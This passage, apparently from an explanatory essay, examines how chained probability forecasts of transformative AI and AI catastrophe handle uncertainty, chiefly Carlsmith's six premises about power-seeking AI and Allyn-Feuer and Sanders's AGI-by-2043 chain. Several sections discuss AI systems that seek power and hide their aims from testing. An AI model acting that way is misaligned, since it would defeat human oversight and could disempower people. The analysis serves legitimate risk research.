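# How chained probability models of transformative AI represent uncertainty about key steps

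## What a chained forecast is and where its uncertainty sits

Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) gives this definition and some cases that would probably meet it. One is AI that can do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Another is AI that could replace human scientists throughout the development of a technology that then sets off such a transition. The definition does not require a system to match people at everything.

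Many forecasters use a chained model to estimate when transformative AI will arrive and, in some cases, how likely it is to end in disaster. They break the future into steps that must all happen or that follow one another. They then state how unsure they are about each step and combine the steps into one answer.

Transformative AI, the event at the end of the chain, is very large and rather loosely defined. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) writes that most people who read the definition, which compares the change to the industrial revolution, imagine something too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger on those measures than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative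 Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what would count as change on that scale. Several chained models avoid part of this problem by forecasting a narrower milestone, such as the full automation of coding.

### Why forecasters build the answer from parts

Forecasters can't estimate the probability of transformative AI by counting past cases, the way an insurer estimates the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires. In roughly the last 10,000 years, Karnofsky finds only two transitions on the scale that transformative AI would cause, and AI caused neither of them.

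*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) takes forecasting by counting past trials about as far as it can go. It forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and no more expensively. Open Philanthropy's summary of the work starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). If each year since the field began in 1956 is a trial, there had been 64 trials and no successes by 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a chance of about 20% from 2021 through 2036.

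Applied in 1956, the same rule gives the new field an implausible 50% chance of success in its first year and 91% within ten. If each month is a trial instead of each year, the first-year figure becomes 92%. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% starting value with lower ones based on loosely similar cases, including ambitious goals in science and engineering and notable mathematical conjectures. He also allowed for the growth in researchers and computing power. His central probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, but even with this careful attempt to stay close to the historical record, his estimates varied eighteenfold, from 1% to 18%. He warned that there are no clear historical analogies and that other authors would have reached different figures.

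It is not clear that asking experts works better. In 2016 Karnofsky complained that researchers who answered surveys mostly gave off-the-cuff answers, with little attempt to break the question into smaller ones that could be investigated. Five years later, in *AI Timelines*, he still found no field of experts devoted to the question, and he based his own view on separate reports on topics such as brains, computing costs and economic history.

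Splitting the question into steps lets forecasters base some of their estimates on evidence. They have no past AI revolutions to study, but they do have data on the cost of computing power and the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The forecast that combines these steps may still be unreliable.

### The chain rule

The probabilities in these models are mostly credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. For example, someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is four times as likely as no rain. A credence does not have to be based on a count of past cases.

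To combine credences about several steps, a forecaster uses the chain rule of probability. For three steps A, B and C it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" marks a conditional probability, the probability of a step on the supposition that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a traveller will get supper at her hotel only if her train arrives on time, she catches the last bus, and the kitchen is still open. She thinks the train has a 0.8 chance of being on time. If it is, she thinks she has a 0.9 chance of catching the bus. If she catches the bus, she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the kitchen will be open. Her chance of supper is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

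It is easy to use the wrong probability for the bus. If the train is late, she still has, say, a 0.1 chance of catching the bus (perhaps it is late too), so her overall chance of catching it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Multiplying by 0.74 instead of 0.9 counts the risk of a late train twice and gives 0.8 × 0.74 × 0.5, or about 0.30, rather than the correct 0.36. One such mistake in a three-step chain has a modest effect, but the error grows when the chain is longer and the steps depend more strongly on each other.

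### Event chains and quantity chains

The traveller's evening is an event chain. Each step either happens or doesn't, and the probabilities multiply.

In a quantity chain, the steps are amounts, such as computing power or months of work, and the forecaster combines them into a date. Suppose a family can move into a house once a builder and then a painter have finished. The builder needs 2, 4 or 9 weeks and the painter 1, 2 or 6, with each value equally likely. Adding the two middle values gives 6 weeks. But the nine possible pairings total 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 10, 11 and 15 weeks, so the median (the value with as many outcomes below it as above) is 8. A family that plans on 6 weeks has a five in nine chance of moving in late. The median is higher than the sum of the middle values because each job can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Many quantities in AI forecasting are lopsided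 in the same way.

The main chained models divide as follows, the first two being event chains and the rest quantity chains:

- Joseph Carlsmith, in a report whose draft dates from April 2021, multiplies through six conditions to reach the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power.
- Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiply through a series of steps to reach the probability of transformative AGI by 2043.
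- Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, spreads probability over the computing power needed to train transformative AI and works out when somebody could afford it. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes her framework as one that treats computing power as a key bottleneck.
- Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the timelines part of the AI 2027 scenario, estimate how long it will take to reach a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.
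- AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to that forecast, simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", which can replace an AI project's entire coding staff.

### Three places for uncertainty

In an event chain, uncertainty appears first in each step's probability. A credence of 0.5 that the kitchen is open already expresses uncertainty. But the traveller may also be unsure whether 0.5 is the right number, and the number alone doesn't show whether it is based on years of staying at that hotel or on a guess. Karnofsky tried to show this difference by giving two lower bounds for the chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He put the chance at 10% or more, a bound he called moderately robust, and added that he was highly confident a thorough investigation would leave it at 1% or more.

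A quantity chain represents uncertainty with a distribution, which spreads probability over the values a quantity might take. A forecaster can instead use a point estimate, a single number with no range. Lifland and Jurkovic do both in one table. They use a point estimate of 15 minutes for the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a leading AI could then complete 80% of the time. They estimate that this length takes 4.5 months to double, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

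An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. It usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on either side. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will reach that level by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A reader who takes the median to mean "2029 to 2031" would greatly underestimate his uncertainty.

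Forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation to turn a range for each step into a range for the answer. They can't write out every case, as one can with the nine for the builder and the painter, because there may be dozens of inputs, each of which can take any value in a range. Instead, a computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the model, records the result, and repeats this many times. The recorded results approximate the distribution of the answer, and the forecaster reads the median and the 80% interval off them.

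The forecaster also has to decide whether to draw the inputs separately or together. An old, awkward house will probably slow both the builder and the painter. In the extreme case, where the short, middle and long times always go together, the only possible totals are 3, 6 and 15 weeks, and the chance of waiting 15 weeks rises from one in nine to one in three, even though the ranges for the two jobs haven't changed. Lifland and Jurkovic draw several of their stages with a positive correlation because if one capability turns out hard to achieve, the others probably will too.

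Structural uncertainty is statisticians' term for doubt about a model's form, meaning which steps it has, their order, and the equations that join them. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a number in a model whose form is taken as given. Ranges and simulations represent parameter uncertainty well, but they capture much less structural uncertainty because every run uses the same equations. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's work notes that anyone who forecasts AGI by listing the steps to it and estimating how long each will take may be wrong about which steps are required.

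The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, addressed much the same question with eight in Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa thought the larger model was too sensitive to the measured length of tasks that AI can complete. According to him, one of its parameters, which governs whether that length grows faster than exponentially, could shift the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

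Kwa models a feedback loop in which more computing power and better software let AI take over a larger share *f* of research tasks. People concentrate on the tasks that remain, research speeds up, and software improves faster. When the automated tasks take almost no time, the speedup from automation is 1/(1 − *f*). He assumes that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which means a speedup of between 1.33 and 2. At 99% automation, the speedup would be 100. In his equations, *f* approaches 1 but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off above 100% (at 105% by default), so at some level of capability no coding is left for people. No values of Kwa's eight parameters turn his curve into that one, so his simulated spread of dates omits the structural uncertainty about which curve is right.

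His median date for 99% automation of AI research and development is 2032, and he concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement between the models offers only limited reassurance, because he derived the small model from the large one, spent about 15 hours on it, and describes the inputs as educated guesses. He also thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it, and much of the structural uncertainty is now about whether either of those will happen.

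### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

The choice between a conjunctive and a disjunctive model pushes the estimate in a predictable direction. A conjunctive model requires every step to happen, while a disjunctive model requires only one of several routes. According to EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a conjunctive model of disaster can never give a probability higher than that of its least likely condition, and a disjunctive model can never give one lower than that of its most likely route.

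Adding a step to a conjunctive forecast lowers its final probability if the step adds a new requirement. Six steps with a conditional probability of 0.8 each give 26%, and a seventh lowers this to 21%. Splitting an existing 0.8 step in two changes nothing, provided the conditional probabilities of the two parts still multiply to 0.8. In a disjunctive forecast, more routes raise the final probability. Three independent routes at 10% each give 27%, and six give 47%.

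The EA Forum uses Carlsmith's six conditions as its conjunctive example for AI risk and contrasts them with a 2022 essay in which Nate Soares argues that any of several conditions could bring catastrophe. In a chapter on disjunctive scenarios of catastrophic AI risk, Kaj Sotala also lists ways AI might become dangerously capable or gain autonomy, any one of which could be enough. Whether a model is conjunctive or disjunctive depends on the outcome being explained. If disaster requires all six of Carlsmith's conditions, the same model is disjunctive about safety, because the failure of any one condition would prevent disaster.

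Real cases mix conjunctive and disjunctive conditions. A disaster might require either conditions 1 and 2 together or condition 3 alone. If conditions 1 and 2 have a joint probability of 0.2 and condition 3 has an independent probability of 0.1, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* proposes a mixture of this sort. Disaster from any particular AGI project needs several things to go wrong and is relatively unlikely, but there will be many projects over time, and one disaster is enough. If each of 20 projects has a 5% chance of disaster and the projects are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 64%. That increase depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. If the projects all rely on the same safety method, and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the chance is only 5%.

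## One probability for each step, and how the steps depend on each other

Dependence between the 20 AGI projects lowered the chance of disaster, but when every step of a chain must happen, dependence between the steps usually raises the probability of the final outcome. Much of the argument about this effect concerns two forecasts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability of a catastrophe from AI by 2070. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the probability that a very demanding form of AGI will arrive by 2043.

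### Six premises about catastrophe

Carlsmith's chain is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain from power over people.

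All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability supposes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems and can afford to | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
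| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, in the last row, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach.

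The third premise is hard to judge because it is a comparison. Carlsmith expected a fully safe APS system to be very difficult to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he was much less sure how hard that would be. He was also unsure how often dangerous systems would look attractive to deploy. He expected ordinary testing to expose many of them unless they hid their aims, and he couldn't tell how common such deception would be.

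He went up to 65% for the fourth premise, because if the first three are true, people will already be tempted to use dangerous systems. He went back down to 40% for the fifth, because a world that had suffered a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, might still manage to stop the systems responsible.

The 40% in the fifth row is the probability that humanity loses power if the earlier premises hold. His overall probability that humanity loses power by this route is the 5.4% in the last column. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* restates the premises as unconditional claims. That is a reasonable way to set out an argument, but the percentages in the table apply only to the conditional premises.

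Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and he didn't think his premises were precise enough for a prediction market. He gave probabilities mainly because readers would learn less about what he believed from a phrase like "significant risk", and would have less to disagree with. He also had two doubts about the argument as a whole. The first was that the future it described seemed very specific, and he had a sense that such visions usually turn out wrong. The second was that he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

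The total is very sensitive to the inputs. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the forum post releasing the draft, Carlsmith gave low-end and high-end figures of 0.1% and 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the individual premises, but modest increases could account for the change. Raising each of the first five credences by about 15% of its value (for example, 65% to 75%, 80% to 92%, and 40% to 46%) would double the total.

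### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote their essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can be quickly and affordably trained to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI, and count it as achieved by 2043 only if companies have already deployed such systems at scale by then. Self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver would not be enough to meet this definition. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%.

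| Step, by 2043 | Probability given earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
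| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 1.1%. Those of the other five, which are all about avoiding obstacles such as wars, pandemics and regulation, multiply to 38%. The forecast would therefore be very low even without these obstacles.

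The step about running costs has the lowest probability, which is itself calculated from a short chain of quantities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need between one ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They judged computer hardware in 2023 to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. They combined their distribution for what AGI needs with their distribution for what hardware can deliver, and got 16%.

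They admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low answer, but they defend theirs on two grounds. They kept the steps generic, so the chain doesn't depend on one particular kind of algorithm. They also tried to use conditional probabilities throughout. For example, they think companies would build chip factories and power stations far faster in a world on track for AGI.

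Conditioning also made some of their steps less likely. Governments that can see AGI coming have more reason to regulate it, and rival countries have more reason to go to war over it. So conditioning can lower the product of the probabilities, although most discussion of the subject assumes it has the opposite effect.

A commenter on the EA Forum asked what the 60% probability in the first step referred to. If it meant that people will invent algorithms that would work given unlimited time and computing power, 60% seemed surprisingly low to the commenter, who thought such algorithms might already exist. If it meant algorithms that work in practice, the commenter didn't see why the next steps should lower the probability so much further for slow learning and high costs. The authors replied that they meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing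 power.

That answer leaves an overlap. Algorithms that can learn nearly anything in a realistic time have already overcome a good part of the difficulty in the second step, yet that step still gets only 40%. The paper keeps the figure low because algorithms that arrive in 2038 would leave only about four years to train systems on nearly every human task, some of which need slow practice in the real world. The 40% is therefore an average over early and late arrivals, and a yes-or-no step can't show which of them the forecaster has in mind. If the overlap justified raising the 40% to 80%, the total would double from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is still far from the judges' estimates.

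Developments up to late 2026 provide much more evidence about some of these steps than others. New results on AI capabilities are evidence about the algorithms and, less directly, about the speed of learning. How fast companies build chip factories and power stations is evidence about the fifth step, but neither this nor the capability results provide much evidence about robots.

The cost of running models matters most, because that step has the lowest probability and so the most room to rise. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a system making a thousand calls a second to GPT-4, then a leading model, could easily cost more than $100,000 an hour, four thousand times their limit of $25. An updated estimate should use the price of having a current system do an hour's worth of real human work, including its failed attempts. A lower price per word isn't enough, because a cheaper model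 may not be able to do the work.

If the new evidence raised the 16% to 50%, the total would become 1.25%. If the first three steps were all certain, it would be 10%, and if chips and power were certain too, 23%. In practice, one piece of evidence should change the probabilities of several steps at once. The amount of computing power an AGI needs determines both what it costs to run and how many chips the world must make. The paper's estimate of the silicon wafers needed ranges from about 100,000 to about a billion. If running costs fall because AGI needs less computing power than expected, the low end of that range becomes more likely, and so does success at the fifth step, chips and power.

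In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that 0.4% may be less confident than it seems. If a 20-sided die is weighted in some unknown way, 5% seems a more sensible starting estimate of the chance that it lands on 20 than 50%, even though it either will or won't. They think transformative AGI is more like one face of the die than one side of a coin. They list 20 ways the world might miss it by 2043 and two ways it might arrive, which would suggest a starting point of 2 in 22, or 9%.

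They also point out a problem with this approach, which is that someone who listed 20 ways to succeed and two ways to fail could start from 91%. The appendix shows that a low estimate isn't necessarily arrogant, since the right starting point depends on how one divides up the possibilities. But it gives no reason to prefer their division, and even their own starting point is more than 20 times higher than 0.4%. The rest of the difference comes entirely from the ten numbers in the table.

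### The charges against multiplying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a wrongly low probability by splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying. Carlsmith met this objection as soon as he released *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In the first long comment, a reader pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe amounts to 95% confidence that there won't be one. The reader argued that if catastrophe is coming, someone who studied the question carefully shouldn't end up so confident that it isn't. The reader concluded that something must be wrong with the method, and guessed first that it was the multiple-stage fallacy.

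The reader accepted that this can't be right in every case. As with the 20-sided die, if an urn holds balls of 17 colours, it is sensible to be about 94% confident that the next one won't be magenta, even if it then turns out to be magenta. The disagreement is about whether catastrophe from AI is one of many possible outcomes or the one the world is heading for unless something stops it.

The name "multiple-stage fallacy" covers at least three different complaints, and they don't apply equally well to the two forecasts.

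One complaint is that people fail to condition. They write "given the earlier steps" next to a probability but estimate it from what they believe today. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise properly, a forecaster has to imagine that companies deployed dangerous systems, that any earlier warnings didn't prevent a disaster, and that the damage passed a trillion dollars. If she had expected governments and companies to cope, she would by then have been wrong several times in a row, and she should have much less faith in them at the next step. If she keeps her original faith, her estimate for that step will be too low, and so will the product of the probabilities.

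Another complaint is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Suppose each of ten steps has a 99% chance given the ones before it, so the whole chain has about a 90% chance. A forecaster who gives each step only 90% will get about 35% for the chain. Dividing the chain into more steps makes this error worse, so an advocate can make an outcome look unlikely by adding steps.

It is less clear that this explains the low totals in the two real forecasts. Reluctance to be extreme also affects unlikely steps. If a forecaster gives 10% to a step that really has a 1% chance, the product comes out ten times too high. One way to look for the effect is to push every estimate away from 50% by the same rule, such as squaring the odds, and recalculate the total. An estimate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 94%, while 40% becomes 31%. Doing this to all six of Carlsmith's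 credences raises the total from 5.1% to 5.3%. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the total falls from 0.4% to 0.15%, mainly because their 16% for running costs drops to 3.5%. Uniform timidity therefore can't explain why either total is low. The calculation can't rule out that a forecaster was timid about some steps and not others.

The remaining objection, which Carlsmith accepts, is that the outcome might come about in a way that isn't on the list. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of Carlsmith's definition might seek power anyway. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

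Carlsmith argued in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that nearly any catastrophe of this kind requires the last three premises to hold, and that the premise about timing is fairly weak. Most of the routes his estimate leaves out must therefore be ones in which the incentives weren't strong, or safe systems weren't much harder to build. He didn't think these made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would double to about 10%. Some critics would put the share higher, since they can easily imagine an AI takeover without strong incentives to build APS systems in particular.

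The commenter who questioned the 60% for algorithms made a similar complaint, that a chain requiring every part to reach a fixed standard leaves out the possibility that a very good part can make up for a poor one. If five independent quantities each follow a bell curve, the chance that their sum is above average is 50%, but the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, which would be far too low as an estimate of the first. The commenter later took back part of the criticism, because the essay's estimate of running costs does allow for software much more efficient than the brain. The criticism applies better to the chain as a whole. For instance, if AI that could do every kind of office work sped up research enough to solve robotics, the robots wouldn't be a separate step of the same difficulty.

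### The case for multiplying anyway

The chain rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are right and every step is necessary, the product is right too, however small it is and however many steps there are. The three complaints are all about what people put into the calculation.

Carlsmith adds that a forecaster who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly, without breaking the claim into steps, may not notice how many things have to happen for it to occur. Using very few premises can hide these requirements too. Pointing out a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some outcomes do have many requirements.

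Forecasting practice gives him some support. Another commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* said that better forecasters often break questions into steps like this, though the longest chain the commenter recalled using had four. In geopolitics, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. A tense incident makes them think of war, and they raise its probability too far. Estimating the probability of each intermediate step usually brings the overall estimate down. The same commenter warned that listing several paths to an outcome, each not too unlikely, can mislead in the opposite direction by making the outcome seem almost inevitable.

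To test whether the number of premises had lowered his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three: people can build APS systems and afford to do so (65%), safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and deployed systems then disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%.

The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it doesn't assume strong incentives. If strong incentives have an 80% chance, and the premise has a 40% chance given them, then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × *x* = 0.35, where *x* is the premise's chance without strong incentives. He must therefore have put *x* at 15%. That fits his explanation that dangerous systems would have more trouble looking attractive if nobody badly wanted APS systems.

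Every catastrophe that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter version should give at least 5.1%. It gives slightly less, but the gap is far too small to matter for numbers this rough. The bigger weakness is that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent across the versions. He didn't think the exercise did much to remove bias. A better test would give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

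Good Judgment, a forecasting company, provided something closer to an independent check by asking superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) to estimate the same premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports their medians from May 2023 as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The product of these medians is 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times as high.

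Taking medians could produce this by itself, though the gap looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three people estimate a two-step chain. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another 20% and 20%, and the last 90% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 4% and 9%, so the median product is 9%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%, even though nobody made a mistake. To know whether multiplying lowered the superforecasters' estimates, one would need to compare each person's product with that person's direct estimate. Good Judgment did ask them whether the two differed, and in which direction.

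A chain also shows where forecasters disagree, which their overall estimates alone would not reveal. The superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, against Carlsmith's 5%, but they gave the first three premises together a probability of 42%, twice his 21%. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from the later premises. The largest disagreement is over whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the loss of human control, where they gave 5% and he gave 40%.

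Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions that run for decades, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is. The last premise, to which they gave 40% and he had given 95%, is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He also thought this was largely a question of ethics, which skill at forecasting elections doesn't obviously help answer.

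### When one hidden fact affects every step

The complaint about conditioning is the one with the most room to change a total. A small example shows how much.

Suppose a project has three steps, and the world is either "easy" or "hard". Each step has a 90% chance of success in an easy world and a 10% chance in a hard one. The steps are independent once we know which world we are in, but for now we think the two are equally likely.

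Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Multiplying three of these gives 12.5%. But the true chance that all three succeed is the average of the chances in the two worlds:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 36.5%

The chain rule gives the same answer if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The first step has a 50% chance. Success is nine times as likely in an easy world as in a hard one, so if the first step succeeds, the probability that the world is easy rises from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% chance. If it also succeeds, the probability that the world is easy rises to almost 99%, and the third step has an 89% chance. The product of 50%, 82% and 89% is 36.5%.

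The first success helps the forecaster predict the second only because it is evidence about something that affects them both. None of the steps here causes another, so a forecaster who looks for ways one step might lead to the next will find none, and can easily miss this kind of dependence and treat the steps as independent.

The error grows quickly with the length of the chain. For six such steps, multiplying the 50% averages gives 1.6%, while the true figure is 27%. The error also depends on how different the two worlds are. For two steps, multiplying the averages gives 25%, while the true figure is 41%. The difference of 16 percentage points is the variance of the step's success rate across the two worlds, which is 0.4² because each world's rate is 0.4 from the average. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the difference would be only one percentage point.

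Dependence makes the steps more likely to succeed or fail together, but it doesn't make success more likely in general. In the three-step example, all the steps also fail 36.5% of the time, and the expected number of successes is 1.5 whether or not the steps are dependent. If the project needed only one of the three steps, dependence would lower its chance of success from 87.5% to 63.5%.

For Carlsmith's chain, the hidden fact might be how easily people can make an AI system pursue the goals they intend, or how well institutions respond to danger. Either would affect several premises at once. If forecasters kept such facts in mind when estimating every conditional probability, their product already accounts for the dependence, and correcting it upwards would count the dependence twice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether forecasters did this.

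### Thirteen correlations out of fifteen

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review Carlsmith's draft, and most of them gave their own probabilities for the premises. The philosopher David Thorstad's overall probability was the lowest, at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares's was the highest, at more than 77%. For the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build, Thorstad gave 0.1% and Daniel Kokotajlo gave 75%.

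A 2023 analysis of these reviews looked at whether reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also tended to give the others high probabilities. It converted the probabilities to log-odds, which spread out the values near 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlation for each of the 15 pairs among the six premises. Thirteen of the correlations were positive.

If the 15 correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time. They aren't independent, because they all come from the same few people and the same six columns of numbers. The analyst acknowledged this and warned readers to put almost no weight on the 0.4% figure.

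Even if the pattern is real, it means that reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the rest, which doesn't imply that the events depend on each other. Suppose the traveller in the earlier example asks ten friends how likely her train is to be late and how likely the hotel kitchen is to be shut. Her gloomy friends will give high numbers for both and her cheerful friends low numbers for both, so the answers will be positively correlated even if the train and the kitchen have nothing to do with each other. Conversely, if all ten friends gave the same two numbers, there would be no correlation to measure, even if a single snowstorm was about to delay the train and keep the cook at home.

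Each reviewer was supposed to estimate every premise assuming that the earlier ones were true. The pattern also doesn't show that any of them failed to do this, because ten people who did it perfectly but disagreed about how dangerous AI is would produce the same sort of correlations.

The reviewers' differences in outlook do matter to somebody who doesn't know which of them to believe. For that person, the reviewers are like the easy and hard worlds. If the first three premises came true, this would be evidence in favour of the reviewers who had expected them to, and a reason to listen to those reviewers about the fourth. Similarly, according to the 2023 analysis, people who find that they have been wrong several times in the same direction should start to trust whoever was right, even if they can't see what those people understood.

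This affects how to combine the reviews. Nine reviewers gave a number for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's six numbers and then averaging the nine products gives 11%. Only the second method keeps each reviewer's answers together, so it is the better choice for someone who thinks that one of the nine is roughly right but has no idea which. However, it also lets a few reviewers dominate the average. Kokotajlo's product is 44%, and he and Eli Lifland account for nearly three quarters of the 11%.

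Kokotajlo also gave an overall probability of 65%, well above the product of his own premise probabilities. He and Soares were the two reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry. The other eight who answered every premise gave totals that match their products almost exactly, presumably because most of them multiplied. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith had predicted that people who rejected his answer would mostly disagree with him about the premises, and not only about whether to multiply them. This is plainly true of Soares, who cut the chain to three steps, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and would still have disagreed with Carlsmith however Carlsmith's six numbers were combined.

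## Ranges around each probability

Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and they disagreed widely on some. Averaging their answers gives each premise a single probability but removes the disagreement from the model. To preserve this disagreement, some forecasters replace each step's probability with a distribution over its possible values and use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate.

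### Being unsure of a probability

Two coins can illustrate what a range around a probability means. One is fair. The other is drawn at random from a bag in which half the coins land heads 99% of the time and half land heads 1% of the time. The coins are equivalent for a bet on the first toss, because the coin from the bag also has a 50% chance of landing heads (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5). If both land heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin but rises to 98% for the coin from the bag.

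The range describes how far a forecaster's probability would move if she learned a particular fact, such as which way a coin is weighted. Two forecasters might both give 50% to a step in an AI forecast, one expecting years of research to leave her estimate near 50% and the other choosing 50% because she expects the research to move it to either 10% or 90%.

For a bet on a single event, the two layers of uncertainty combine into a single probability. Someone who is 40% confident that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and 60% confident that the chance is 45%, should put the overall chance of a win at 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 55%.

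### Resampling a survey

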